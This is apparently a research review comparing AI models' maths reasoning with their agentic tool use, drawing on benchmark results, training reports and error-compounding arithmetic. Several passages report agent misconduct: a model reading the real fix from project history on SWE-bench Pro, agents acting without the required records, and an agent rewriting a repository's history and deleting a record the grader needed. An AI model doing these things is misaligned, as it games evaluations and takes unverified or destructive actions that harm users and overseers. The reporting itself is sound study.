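The problems come from the GSM8K set. In one, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the answer is her total, 72. Zhu and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet split each problem into a question and a set of facts, then write a document around each fact. The April figure might become a chat between Natalia and her father. The agent receives only the question, "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether?", and has to find the facts in a database.

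The full database holds 32,315 documents from 7,323 problems. Zhu and colleagues added dates to distinguish problems that share a name. They also removed the names from 30% of the documents so that an agent could not find everything by searching for a name. They kept only the problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could solve from the documents. The agent can search for the five closest documents or ask for the next five.

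One of the harder questions is "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" The answer depends on six documents, which give the number of apples each of them bought, the price, and the discount. If $n$ is the number of apples, $p$ the price of one and $d$ the discount in dollars, the answer is

$$(n_K\,p_K - d_K) - (n_B\,p_B - d_B).$$

The arithmetic is trivial, but the question doesn't mention apples or discounts. OpenAI's o3 needed 35 searches to find all six documents. It found Becky's discount record on its fifth search, but in most of the next 24 it only reworded the question, combining the names and the date with different words for payment. In a few it guessed what the payments were for, such as electricity, lunch or a field trip. It did not look for a discount record for Kelly until search 30. On search 31 it tried the word "coupon" and found Kelly's order and her discount.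 It found the other three documents within four more searches.

| Model | Correct answers | Searches per problem | Runs that found every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68% | 13.3 | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 10.0 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 7.4 | 42% |
| Grok 4 | 53% | 7.2 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | 2.9 | 25% |
| Kimi K2 | 37% | 5.4 | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 23% | 1.9 | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19% | 0.9 | 8% |

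GPT-5 scores about 33 points higher when the facts are in the prompt, so arithmetic accounts for very little of its lost score. The models that searched most did best, but they did not always need every document. o3 had all the documents in 53% of its runs and answered correctly in 68%. Even if it got every run with all the documents right, it must also have got at least 30% of the others right. Some facts may have been unnecessary or easy to guess.

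Zhu and colleagues argue that the weaker models fail to revisit earlier searches. They sorted the documents into 250 groups by meaning and counted a search as a revisit if it went back to a group the agent had left. 25% of o3's searches were revisits, compared with 7% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and none of DeepSeek-V3's. The definition explains part of this difference, because a revisit takes at least three searches and DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one. But among runs that reached at least three groups, o3 still revisited twice as often as Gemini.

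The evidence that revisiting earlier searches causes higher scores is weaker. A tool for repeating them raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 37% to 46%, but a tool that only copied out the model's own thoughts raised it just as much. When Kimi was made to search longer, it ran 25 searches per problem instead of five and found every document it needed in 44% of runs, up from 24%, but its accuracy rose only to 40%. It must have answered some problems wrongly even after finding all the documents.

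These results have several limits. Zhu and colleagues sampled 100 problems, which gives o3's score a standard error of nearly five points, and the sample included 12 problems that no model solved. Scores can also depend on the size of the database, as Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 38% to 62% when it searched a sixteenth of the documents. Replies were capped at 4,096 tokens, though GPT-5 averaged only about 600 per search. All the models ran in one scaffold, which did not suit some of them. DeepSeek R1, which solves 74% of AIME problems, scored below 1% because it uses a different format for tool calls, and Zhu and colleagues left it out of the comparison.

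### Acting before the facts are in

The newest model in those results is GPT-5. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, made a similar comparison with models from 2026. Their test, SafeActBench, has 656 cases in fields such as customer service, finance and healthcare. In 86 of them, the model reads about a proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it or defer it. In the rest, it has to look up the facts and then act, or correctly do nothing. These are the percentages of cases handled correctly by three models in their developers' own scaffolds:

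| Type of case | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge a proposed action | 97.7 | 96.5 | 97.7 |
| Investigate, then do nothing | 63.4 | 65.7 | 34.3 |
| Investigate, then take one action | 60.3 | 52.7 | 32.1 |
| Take several actions in a fixed order | 60.6 | 58.3 | 12.1 |
| Take several actions in a partly free order | 65.9 | 64.4 | 34.1 |

Lin and colleagues tested three combinations of model and scaffold on the same single-action cases, both as judgment questions and as interactive tasks. All three judged at least 95% of the cases correctly but carried out at most 52% correctly, so poor judgment alone does not explain the interactive failures.

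Most single-action failures came from acting too early. In the runs where Opus 5 acted, it did so before it had the required facts 38.8% of the time. When it waited for them, it always succeeded. The expected success rate is therefore (1 − 0.388) × 1.00, or about 61%, close to the actual 60.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol acted too early in 45.8% of the runs where it acted and succeeded in 97.2% of the others. The same calculation gives 52.7%, which matches its score.

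SafeActBench's scoring is much stricter than that of most agentic tests. An agent fails if it refunds a duplicate charge to the right customer for the right amount without checking that the charge is a duplicate. A test that only compares final databases, such as τ-bench, would pass that agent. So Opus 5 probably reached the right result in more than 60% of these cases. But an agent that skips the check could also refund a charge that isn't a duplicate.

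### Unneeded tools and invented ones

Agents also call tools they don't need. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that when every available tool was irrelevant to the request, the best models called one about 20% of the time, and open-source models up to 37.5%. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), two of the models used a calculator for every multiplication, whether or not they could do it unaided. The unneeded calls mostly just wasted time and almost never made a correct answer wrong, except with a small Llama model, which changed 166 correct answers to wrong ones.

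Telling a model to use fewer tools is an imprecise way to reduce overuse. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts discouraging tool use also cut calls on hard tasks that required them.

Unneeded tools can lower a mathematics score. *AlphaDiana* (2026) gave a Kimi model four attempts at each of the 30 AIME 2026 problems in OpenCode, a coding scaffold. With its usual tools, the model got 104 of the 120 attempts right. Without them, it got 116 right, solving 29 problems every time and failing the remaining one every time. Removing the tools raised the share of correct attempts (pass@1) from 87% to 97%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) from 100% to 97%. The tools helped with one problem and made the model less consistent on the others. In a different scaffold, ZeroClaw, removing tools lowered accuracy in three of four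 comparisons.

A worse error is to invent a tool. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with requests for 296 tools that the scaffold does not supply. For example, a user might ask the model to find an address with a restaurant-lookup tool when it has no tools at all. The model should reply that it can't do this, and it fails if it makes up a call and a result. In a second version, the scaffold offers one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the question is about the weather.

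Yin and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. One copy learned to call tools directly and another to write out its reasoning first:

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Failures with no tools | Failures with one irrelevant tool | Reward on real tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
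| Trained to think, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

Training the model only on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also increased failures. This is the most direct evidence that training a model to reason can damage its behaviour as an agent. An instruction not to use tools that hadn't been provided barely helped, reducing the failure rate from 90.2% to 87.5%.

Yin and colleagues attribute the jump to the reasoning step, because everything else about the two training runs was the same. But the copy that reasoned first also learned far more from its training, as its reward shows, so it may have developed a stronger habit of calling tools regardless of the request. It also became better at multi-turn tool use, with its score on a separate test rising from 13.6% to 23.5%.

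The effect was also much smaller in a newer family of models. With no tools available, turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, an increase of about four requests out of 296. With an irrelevant tool available, the rate rose from 36% to 57%. All of these tests stop after a single step, so they can't show whether a model would detect its mistake when the scaffold returned an error.

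### Misreading what comes back

An agent can call the right tool and then ignore the result. In 43 of their single-action cases, Lin and colleagues removed a record that the agent needed to justify acting. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted in 23 cases each, and GLM-5.2 in 20. In 65 of these 66 runs, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record. Some of those calls may have come after the action, but in most runs the agent had probably seen that the record was missing before it acted.

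Oddly, false reassurance made the agents more careful. When the requester said somebody had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, the three models acted in only six to ten of the 43 cases. Perhaps the claim helped them notice that the record was missing.

Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, found similar errors when he read 900 records of KAMI runs by hand. The runs covered three models, all with thinking off, on ten tasks. Some models guessed the names of a database's columns instead of looking them up. If the person or item in a request did not exist, they sometimes substituted a similar one. They also used irrelevant data. One database task has six tables, and the agent has to work out which three it needs. Avoiding these errors does not take difficult reasoning, and a model could avoid much of the trouble by inspecting the tables first.

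### Losing track of rules and earlier steps

In longer tasks, an agent also has to remember what it has done and which rules apply. If it issues a refund and then sends the customer the reference number, it must use the number the refund tool returned. In Lin and colleagues' fixed-order cases, Opus 5 reached an action before meeting all its requirements in 36% of runs, and GLM-5.2 did so in 80%. Opus 5 also left the job unfinished in 27% of runs.

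The largest study of agents' transcripts is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026), by a Princeton group. The researchers ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then used language models to search 1,634 transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, and checked a sample by hand. The transcripts came from AssistantBench (errands on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of research papers).

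In over 60% of the failed runs on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the agent's final answer broke an explicit instruction. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card.

On SciCode and CORE-Bench, nearly every run had at least one failed tool call, including the successful runs. Agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed, and agents that checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. These are only correlations, and easier tasks may also be easier to check.

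Some failures were not the model's fault. In about 40% of failed runs, the agent met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Some models also lost marks because of conflicting instructions. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's were to return an answer anyway and mark it as unsuccessful, and these models followed the scaffold.

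### Letting the tool do the thinking

A model can reach a correct answer through poor reasoning. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) collected 1,679 competition problems, including some from AIME, for which Python is useful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter. The interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%, and o4-mini gained the most, going from 45% to 64%.

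The written solutions tended to get worse, however. For example, a model with Python might find a minimum by trying many values and reporting the smallest, while the same model without Python would derive it. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of solutions that both reached the right answer and choose the one with fewer errors. It preferred the solution written without tools 52% of the time on average, and 56% of the time when GPT-5 had written both. The difference is modest, and it reversed for Claude Opus 4, whose tool-assisted solutions won 59% of comparisons. The gap grew with the number of tool calls, but models probably make more calls on harder problems.

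Using code this way can be reasonable. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that worked out a candidate value of √3 from a simple case, then used code to test it on many others. A mathematician might do the same before attempting a proof. On AIME, which marks only the number, a correct answer from a numerical search scores the same as one from a derivation, but the search is a problem when the user needs a reason to believe the answer.

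Some agents call tools without benefiting from them. Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, studied two small models that run code to crop, enlarge or measure images. At least one version without tools could also solve 93% of the problems that one agent solved with tools, and 96% of those the other solved. When asked what a glove in a photograph was made of, an agent wrote a program that only reopened the photograph.

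A stronger agent can use its tools to find somebody else's answer. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repairs whose project histories could contain the real fix. At higher effort, the model spent part of the extra effort looking for the solution instead of working it out. It read the real fix on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at xhigh. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at xhigh fell from 77% to 59%.

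### Can more reasoning make an agent worse?

Kapoor and colleagues wrote in their summary that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs, but their detailed result is milder. They compared two effort settings in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting raised accuracy in 15 combinations and gave equal or lower accuracy in 21. If effort made no difference and ties were rare, chance alone would produce about 18 increases.

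The test of high effort was also weak. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens, while Opus 4.5 used about 17,700 on an average AIME question with thinking on. Some of the benchmarks were also small. τ-bench has only 50 airline tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of seven points. The study shows that a little more thinking did not reliably help agents built on 2025 models, but it doesn't show that thinking usually harmed them.

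Sun and colleagues tested eight newer models at several effort levels. The models often solved more tasks in total at higher effort, but every model failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest level that it had solved at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of the 89 tasks at high effort but only 73 at xhigh, losing eight and gaining five. If each of those 13 changes were a coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time. They ran each of these tasks only once per level. When they repeated runs on another software test, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

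Reversals were less apparent on AIME, but the model had ten attempts at each question there, and a question counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. That rule alone would keep most chance failures from affecting the score.

Comparisons between models can also make reasoning look more harmful than it is. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten models on computer-use tasks with a limit of 20 steps. The models that wrote the most reasoning tended to do worst, with a correlation of −0.70 between reasoning tokens and pass rate. But when the same models went from low to high effort, five improved significantly, four did not change and one got worse. The negative correlation may arise because weak models think longer when they are struggling.

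Only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. Its reasoning kept repeating itself and used up its steps, and it hit the limit in 92% of its failed runs. This comes closest to what researchers mean by overthinking. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) rated agents on how far they relied on their own reasoning instead of feedback from the environment. Length alone did not worsen an agent's rating. Agents rated well if their detailed planning led to actions, or if they repeated the same approach but waited for the result each time.

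Reasoning can also interfere with the tool call itself. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% when it had to reason before acting. The model described the call it was going to make but never produced a valid one. This is a formatting error by an older model, and a current model trained as an agent would be much less likely to make it.

### When reasoning helps

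For recent models, most evidence suggests that more reasoning effort improves agentic performance. Claude Opus 5.5 scores far higher on the largely agentic Intelligence Index at max effort than at low. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of its five-task episodes at its lowest effort level and 100% at its highest. On a harder variant, it completed 10% and 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved. These percentages are rough because each setting had only 20 episodes, but a rise from two completed episodes to 18 is far too large to be luck.

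The benefit seems to depend on how the model uses the extra reasoning. According to *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), agents at higher effort can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already know, and more on looking things up, interpreting results, checking and recovering from errors. Agents skipped these steps in Zhu and colleagues' word problems and in SafeActBench. o3 and GPT-5 led on the word problems because they kept searching. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, stopped after about three searches and did no better than Kimi K2, which wrote only 56 tokens per search.

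Checking only helps if the agent checks the right thing. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, GLM-5.2 passed a task to clean up a code repository when it ran at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a record that the grader required.

Turning reasoning off can leave an agent to find the answer by trial and error. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every reasoning setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. The runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

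## How does training raise one skill without the other?

Training on AIME problems gives a model no direct practice at using tools, but it might help indirectly by making the model better at planning and checking its work. Developers' technical reports and a few controlled experiments partly show how much this happens.

### Learning from right answers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek explained how it trained its R1 reasoning model. It started with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and used reinforcement learning. Each training step had four parts:

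1. The model writes 16 solutions to each of 32 questions in subjects such as mathematics, programming and logic.
2. A program compares each final answer with a key, or runs the code, and rewards the correct solutions. Solutions also earn a reward for following the required format.
3. The program compares each solution's reward with the rewards of the other solutions to the same question.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that better solutions become more likely and worse ones less likely.

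If $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, the comparison in the third part is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose four of the 16 solutions are right, each right answer earns 1 and the format reward is the same for all. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right solution +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A single right solution among 16 would get +3.87, so rare successes count for more. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

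This method produced R1-Zero, whose AIME 2024 score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, during which it generated about 5.3 million solutions. Although nobody graded the working, the solutions became longer and included more checking, presumably because such solutions were right more often.

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 in further stages. Mathematics and practical coding scores did not move together across these stages. Aider-Polyglot tests whether a model can edit programs in several languages.

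| Stage | Main training added | AIME 2024 | SWE-bench Verified | Aider-Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.9% | 43.2% | 12.2% |
| Dev1 | Thousands of readable example solutions | 59.0% | 39.6% | 6.7% |
| Dev2 | More reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 44.6% | 25.6% |
| Dev3 | Examples that included software engineering and general text | 78.1% | 45.6% | 44.8% |
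| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 79.8% | 49.2% | 53.3% |

R1 beat R1-Zero by only two points on AIME but scored more than four times as high on Aider-Polyglot. DeepSeek attributed the improvement at Dev3 to the new training examples, which covered software and general tasks. R1-Zero was also poor at following instructions, so part of its low Aider score may come from badly formatted edits rather than bad programming.

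R1 still could not use tools such as search engines or calculators. DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version, since an environment for practising tool use was "not hard to build". It had also done little reinforcement learning on software tasks because each attempt took so long to evaluate.

### Adding tools to the training loop

In agentic training, the model makes many tool calls before it gets a reward. If an agent looks up a customer's flight correctly but later fails to rebook it, it gets no reward, and the update makes both the correct lookup and the failed rebooking less likely. Over many attempts, the useful steps should still become more likely because they occur more often in successful runs, but this takes more data. Hu and colleagues describe methods that try to reward the steps that contributed to success.

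Long tasks also produce fewer successes to learn from. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 15% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁶) of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts, so it learns nothing from most groups of attempts. Training tasks therefore have to be hard enough to be useful but not so hard that the model always fails.

Agentic training tasks also need working software and a reliable check. For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek collected bugs from GitHub and had an agent install each project and run its tests. It kept a project only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no others. It built 24,667 coding tasks this way. The other training tasks were 50,275 for search, 5,908 for running code and 4,417 for general tool use.

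DeepSeek had a model invent the general tasks, along with their databases, tools and checking programs. One task is to plan a three-day trip with no repeated cities, hotels or restaurants, and a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. Finding a plan that meets all the conditions is hard, but a program can easily check one. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments.

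Training an agent for customer service also requires a customer, which another language model can simulate, as in τ-bench. If the simulated customer gives the wrong details, the agent may get no reward even if it acted correctly.

Agentic training takes a lot of computing because it has to run the workspaces the model acts in, while mathematics training needs only the model and an answer key. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a platform that runs hundreds of thousands of isolated workspaces at once. The platform logs every command and result so that an interrupted attempt can continue without repeating an action such as deleting a file.

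### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek's later releases added more and more agentic training. These are its own scores:

| Release | Added for agentic work | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, January 2025 | Very little | 70.0% | 49.2% |
| R1-0528, May 2025 | Function calling and structured output | 87.5% | 57.6% |
| V3.1, August 2025 | Training for tool use and multi-step tasks | – | 66.0% |
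| V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 | More work on coding and search agents | – | 68.4% |
| V3.2, December 2025 | About 85,000 agentic tasks | 93.1% | 73.1% |
| V4 Pro, April 2026 | An agent specialist among more than ten teacher models | – | 80.6% |

The May update raised R1's mathematics score by 17.5 points but its software repair score by only 8.4. It was also the first version of R1 for which DeepSeek listed tool-use scores, including 53.5% on τ-bench's airline tasks.

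DeepSeek announced V3.1 as its "first step toward the agent era". An unsigned guide, vpssos' *DeepSeek-V3.1 Released*, lists scores of 66.0% for V3.1 and 44.6% for R1-0528 on SWE-bench Verified, and 31.3% and 5.7% respectively on Terminal-Bench. Its SWE-bench figure for R1-0528 is 13 points below the one DeepSeek published in May, probably because the scaffolds differed, so the real improvement is uncertain. CAISI measured gains of about ten points in software repair and four in mathematics.

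Terminus was a smaller update aimed at coding and search agents. In DeepSeek's published results, the model's score rose from 30.0% to 38.5% on BrowseComp, a web-search test, but stayed at about 75% on a set of programming puzzles. Not every result fit this pattern, since scores fell by four points on the Chinese version of BrowseComp and rose by six on Humanity's Last Exam.

V4 came from separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agentic work. DeepSeek merged them by distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate teachers. The student writes its own attempts, and training reduces

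$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ is teacher $i$ and $w_i$ is that teacher's weight. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the student's choice of words departs from the teacher's. The student can thus learn mathematics from one teacher and tool use from another. DeepSeek's experience with V3.2, which also drew on specialists, suggests that one model can hold both skills. After training on the specialists' data, it was only slightly worse than they were, and further reinforcement learning removed the difference.

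The pattern continued in September 2026. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's score rose from 54.4% to 74.2% on DeepSWE, a software test, but by only one point on GPQA Diamond, a science test. However, the GPQA Diamond score had little room to improve, and the model's rating in programming contests also rose.

Both skills improved greatly, and agentic scores rose as DeepSeek added agentic training. The releases differed in other ways too, so the timing alone can't show that this training caused the gains.

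### Kimi K2

Moonshot AI went in the opposite order with Kimi K2 in 2025, training it for tool use before releasing a version with long reasoning, Kimi K2 Thinking. According to *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), synthetic data formed the core of K2's agentic reinforcement learning, as it did for V3.2 and several other models. DeepSeek's comparison shows that an early start with tools did not make K2 Thinking the better agent:

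| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3% | 73.1% |
| τ²-Bench | 74.3% | 80.3% |
| MCP-Mark (work with outside services) | 20.4% | 38.0% |
| Toolathlon (many different tools) | 17.6% | 35.2% |

The two models score nearly the same on mathematics and software repair, but V3.2 scores about twice as high as Kimi on the last two tests. DeepSeek ran MCP-Mark in its own environment, which may have favored V3.2. Kimi also scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, 44.9% to 40.8%.

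Moonshot AI largely closed the gap seen in K2 Thinking within months. In DeepSeek's 2026 comparison, Moonshot's newer Kimi K2.6 scored 50.0% on Toolathlon and V4 Pro scored 51.8%. Moonshot does not publish its agentic training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more practice with tools.

### The same model with thinking off

V4 Pro's results at different reasoning settings show how much each kind of task depends on long written reasoning.

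| Test | Thinking off | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.6% | 79.4% | 80.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 59.1% | 63.3% | 67.9% |
| Toolathlon | 46.3% | 49.0% | 51.8% |

Raising thinking from none to the maximum multiplies the odds that DeepSeek's model solves a mathematics problem by about 43, but raises its odds of repairing a software fault by only half. An agent can run a test and see the result, so it probably needs to work out less in advance. With thinking off, DeepSeek also limited the model to 8,000 tokens of context on the mathematics test, which may have cut some solutions short.

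Some habits that help with mathematics can make an agent perform worse. DeepSeek found that V3.2 often checked its work repeatedly during tool tasks until it ran out of context. The same checking would usually be harmless on AIME, where the problem and its solution fit easily within the context limit.

### Does training on reasoning make better agents?

Yandex's Alice AI Team ran one of the larger experiments on this question for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The team saved copies of its model before and after a training stage devoted mainly to hard reasoning problems, then briefly fine-tuned both copies as agents in the same way.

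| Agentic test | Before the reasoning stage | After |
|---|---|---|
| Function calling (BFCL) | 67.8% | 69.2% |
| τ²-Bench | 69.1% | 73.8% |
| Travel planning (DeepPlanning) | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| VitaBench (everyday services) | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 31.0% | 54.2% |

This stage included records of agents using tools as well as reasoning practice, so the agents' gains, especially with software, could have come from either.

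An earlier version of the stage had no tool-use data. After the same agentic fine-tuning, the resulting model did substantially worse than a Qwen base model on most agentic tests. Adding tool-use data closed much of the gap. Models trained on such data early were also more stable in later reinforcement learning and reached higher performance. The team gives no scores for these results, and the Qwen model differed in many other ways. Still, the improvement from adding tool-use data suggests that training on reasoning alone was not enough for agentic tasks.

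*Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports a smaller experiment in which a small student model learned from a teacher that had practised reasoning without tools. The student answered about 46% of a set of mathematics questions correctly. When it had access to a code interpreter for the same questions, its accuracy fell to 37.7%, although it tried to use the interpreter only 10.4% of the time.

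At least four of the eight lost points come from attempts in which the student didn't use the tool. Even if it could have solved every question in the tool attempts unaided, the other attempts should have contributed at least 35.6 points to its score, but they contributed 31.6. The unfamiliar instructions may have interfered with its reasoning. A second version of the training nearly tripled the student's tool use, but its accuracy was slightly lower still, at 36.5%.

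Mathematics training seems to help with other self-contained questions. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) reports this for models that used tools and trained only on mathematics. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) found that mathematics practice accounted for most of its model's improvement on seven reasoning tests. On simulated household tasks and online shopping, however, the best of its four training mixes combined mathematics with games in which a program checked individual moves.

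### Transfer from agentic practice

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce finished examples word by word. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own attempts, so it also practices recovering from its mistakes. This difference may affect what carries over to other tasks.

*Agentic Critical Training* (2026) compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, only on tasks in a simulated household. Imitating examples left the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, about the same and lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, by 6.9 points. A form of reinforcement learning intended to build critical reasoning gave the best results of the methods tested, with 87.7% on MATH-500 and 53.4% on GPQA Diamond. So agentic training can improve mathematics and science answers even when it includes no mathematics.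 However, these results come from only one model, and the special training objective may matter as much as the use of reinforcement learning.

Transfer can also fail between kinds of tool use. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), fine-tuning a small model on general tools such as web search and calendars lowered its score with scientific tools by 4.9 points. But fine-tuning it on tools from one science improved its performance in others, which shows that supervised training can generalise when the tasks are similar enough.

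DeepSeek found the same kind of limit at a much larger scale. It took a version of V3.2 from before reinforcement learning and trained it only on the synthetic general tasks, with thinking off. The model improved substantially on τ²-Bench, MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, although it had not practised with the tools used in those tests. An earlier model whose reinforcement learning covered only coding and search did not improve on them. If practice at repairing code doesn't carry over to customer service, there is little reason to expect that practice at AIME problems would.

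### Developers' effort or different skills?

One explanation is that developers worked on mathematics first, because it was easy to check, and on agentic tasks later. The history of DeepSeek and Kimi fits this well. R1 was trained very little on tool use, but its successors were trained on it heavily and their tool scores rose quickly. Such rapid progress would be hard to explain if reasoning models were fundamentally limited as agents.

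The other explanation is that the skills differ in kind. The early Yandex model supports this, as do the small student that did worse with a tool and Yin and colleagues' finding that practice on word problems made a model invent more tool calls. Developers also act as if they can't rely on transfer between the skills. DeepSeek trains separate specialists for mathematics and agentic work. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a two-billion-parameter model, argues that mathematical reasoning teaches planning and reflection that agents need, but mathematics makes up only 20 billion of the 200 billion tokens in the model's main categories of agent training data. Most of the rest covers coding, research and other tool use.

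Both explanations are probably partly right. Where developers spent their effort would matter much less if mathematics practice automatically produced good agents. Training in one skill seems to help with the other, but not enough to replace training in it. This is closer to Epoch AI's "contingent" world than its "deep" one, though the experiments on household tasks show that separate training can still have shared benefits.

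We don't know from the evidence so far how large the overlap is in today's leading models. Most of the controlled experiments used small models, and those on larger models changed several things at once. A better test would train three copies of one large model with equal computing budgets, one on mathematics, one on agentic tasks and one on both. All three would then get the same short introduction to the test formats.

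DeepSeek trained V3.2-Speciale, a variant of V3.2, with reinforcement learning only on reasoning data. Speciale scored 96.0% on AIME 2025 and 99.2% on HMMT, compared with 93.1% and 92.5% for the ordinary V3.2. But the published comparison covers only mathematics, programming contests and exam questions, so we can't tell from it whether Speciale is a better or worse agent.

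## How do small error rates grow over long tasks and repeated runs?

A model answers an AIME question in one turn, but an agent may need dozens of correct tool calls to finish a task. A small chance of error at each step can add up to a large chance of failure. The chance of at least one failure also grows when an agent repeats a task and has to succeed every time.

### Errors within one task

Suppose a task has $n$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the chance of success is

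$$P = p^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes a 10-step task 90% of the time, but a 100-step task only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 100-step task 90% of the time.

The chance of success falls to one half after about $0.69/(1-p)$ steps, where $p$ is the chance of getting each step right. That is 34 steps for an agent that gets 98% of them right, and 69 steps for one that gets 99% right. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the agent can manage, but it would raise the average score on a test of 30 single-step questions by only 0.3 of a question.

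Real agents can recover from some errors. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction $r$ of them, the formula becomes

$$P = [1-(1-p)(1-r)]^n.$$

An agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs 90% of its errors completes about 90% of 100-step tasks, the same as if it made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. In practice, agents often recover from errors, as seen in Kapoor and colleagues' transcripts. But an agent can't take back a refund it has paid out, and repairs use up steps and tokens, which may be limited.

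Errors also tend to cluster in particular tasks. Suppose an agent gets every step right on half of its tasks and 98% of steps right on the other half. It averages 99% per step and completes 57% of 100-step tasks, compared with 37% if the errors were spread evenly across all tasks.

One error can also cause others. An agent that misreads a customer's ticket type will then apply the wrong rule and offer the wrong options. These later errors don't affect the outcome if the misreading has already ruined the task, but they make recovery less likely if it was still possible.

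In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 507 business tasks from five domains. Their results give a rough check on how much the number of steps matters. The last column of this table shows the success rate per action that would produce the observed score if $p^n$ were correct.

| Domain | Actions per task | Average success | Implied success per action |
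|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.4 | 58.8% | 89% |
| Auto insurance | 4.7 | 33.2% | 79% |
| IT and HR support at a consultancy | 5.8 | 36.2% | 84% |
| IT support at an online bank | 6.7 | 37.4% | 86% |
| Travel booking | 8.8 | 39.6% | 90% |

For tasks of this size, the kind of work seems to matter more than the number of steps. The models did worst on insurance tasks, which are nearly as short as retail tasks. They also did worse on travel tasks than on retail tasks, which need half as many actions, but outside retail, average success rises with the number of actions. Li and colleagues suggest that models do better on retail tasks because they are more familiar with standard shopping procedures.

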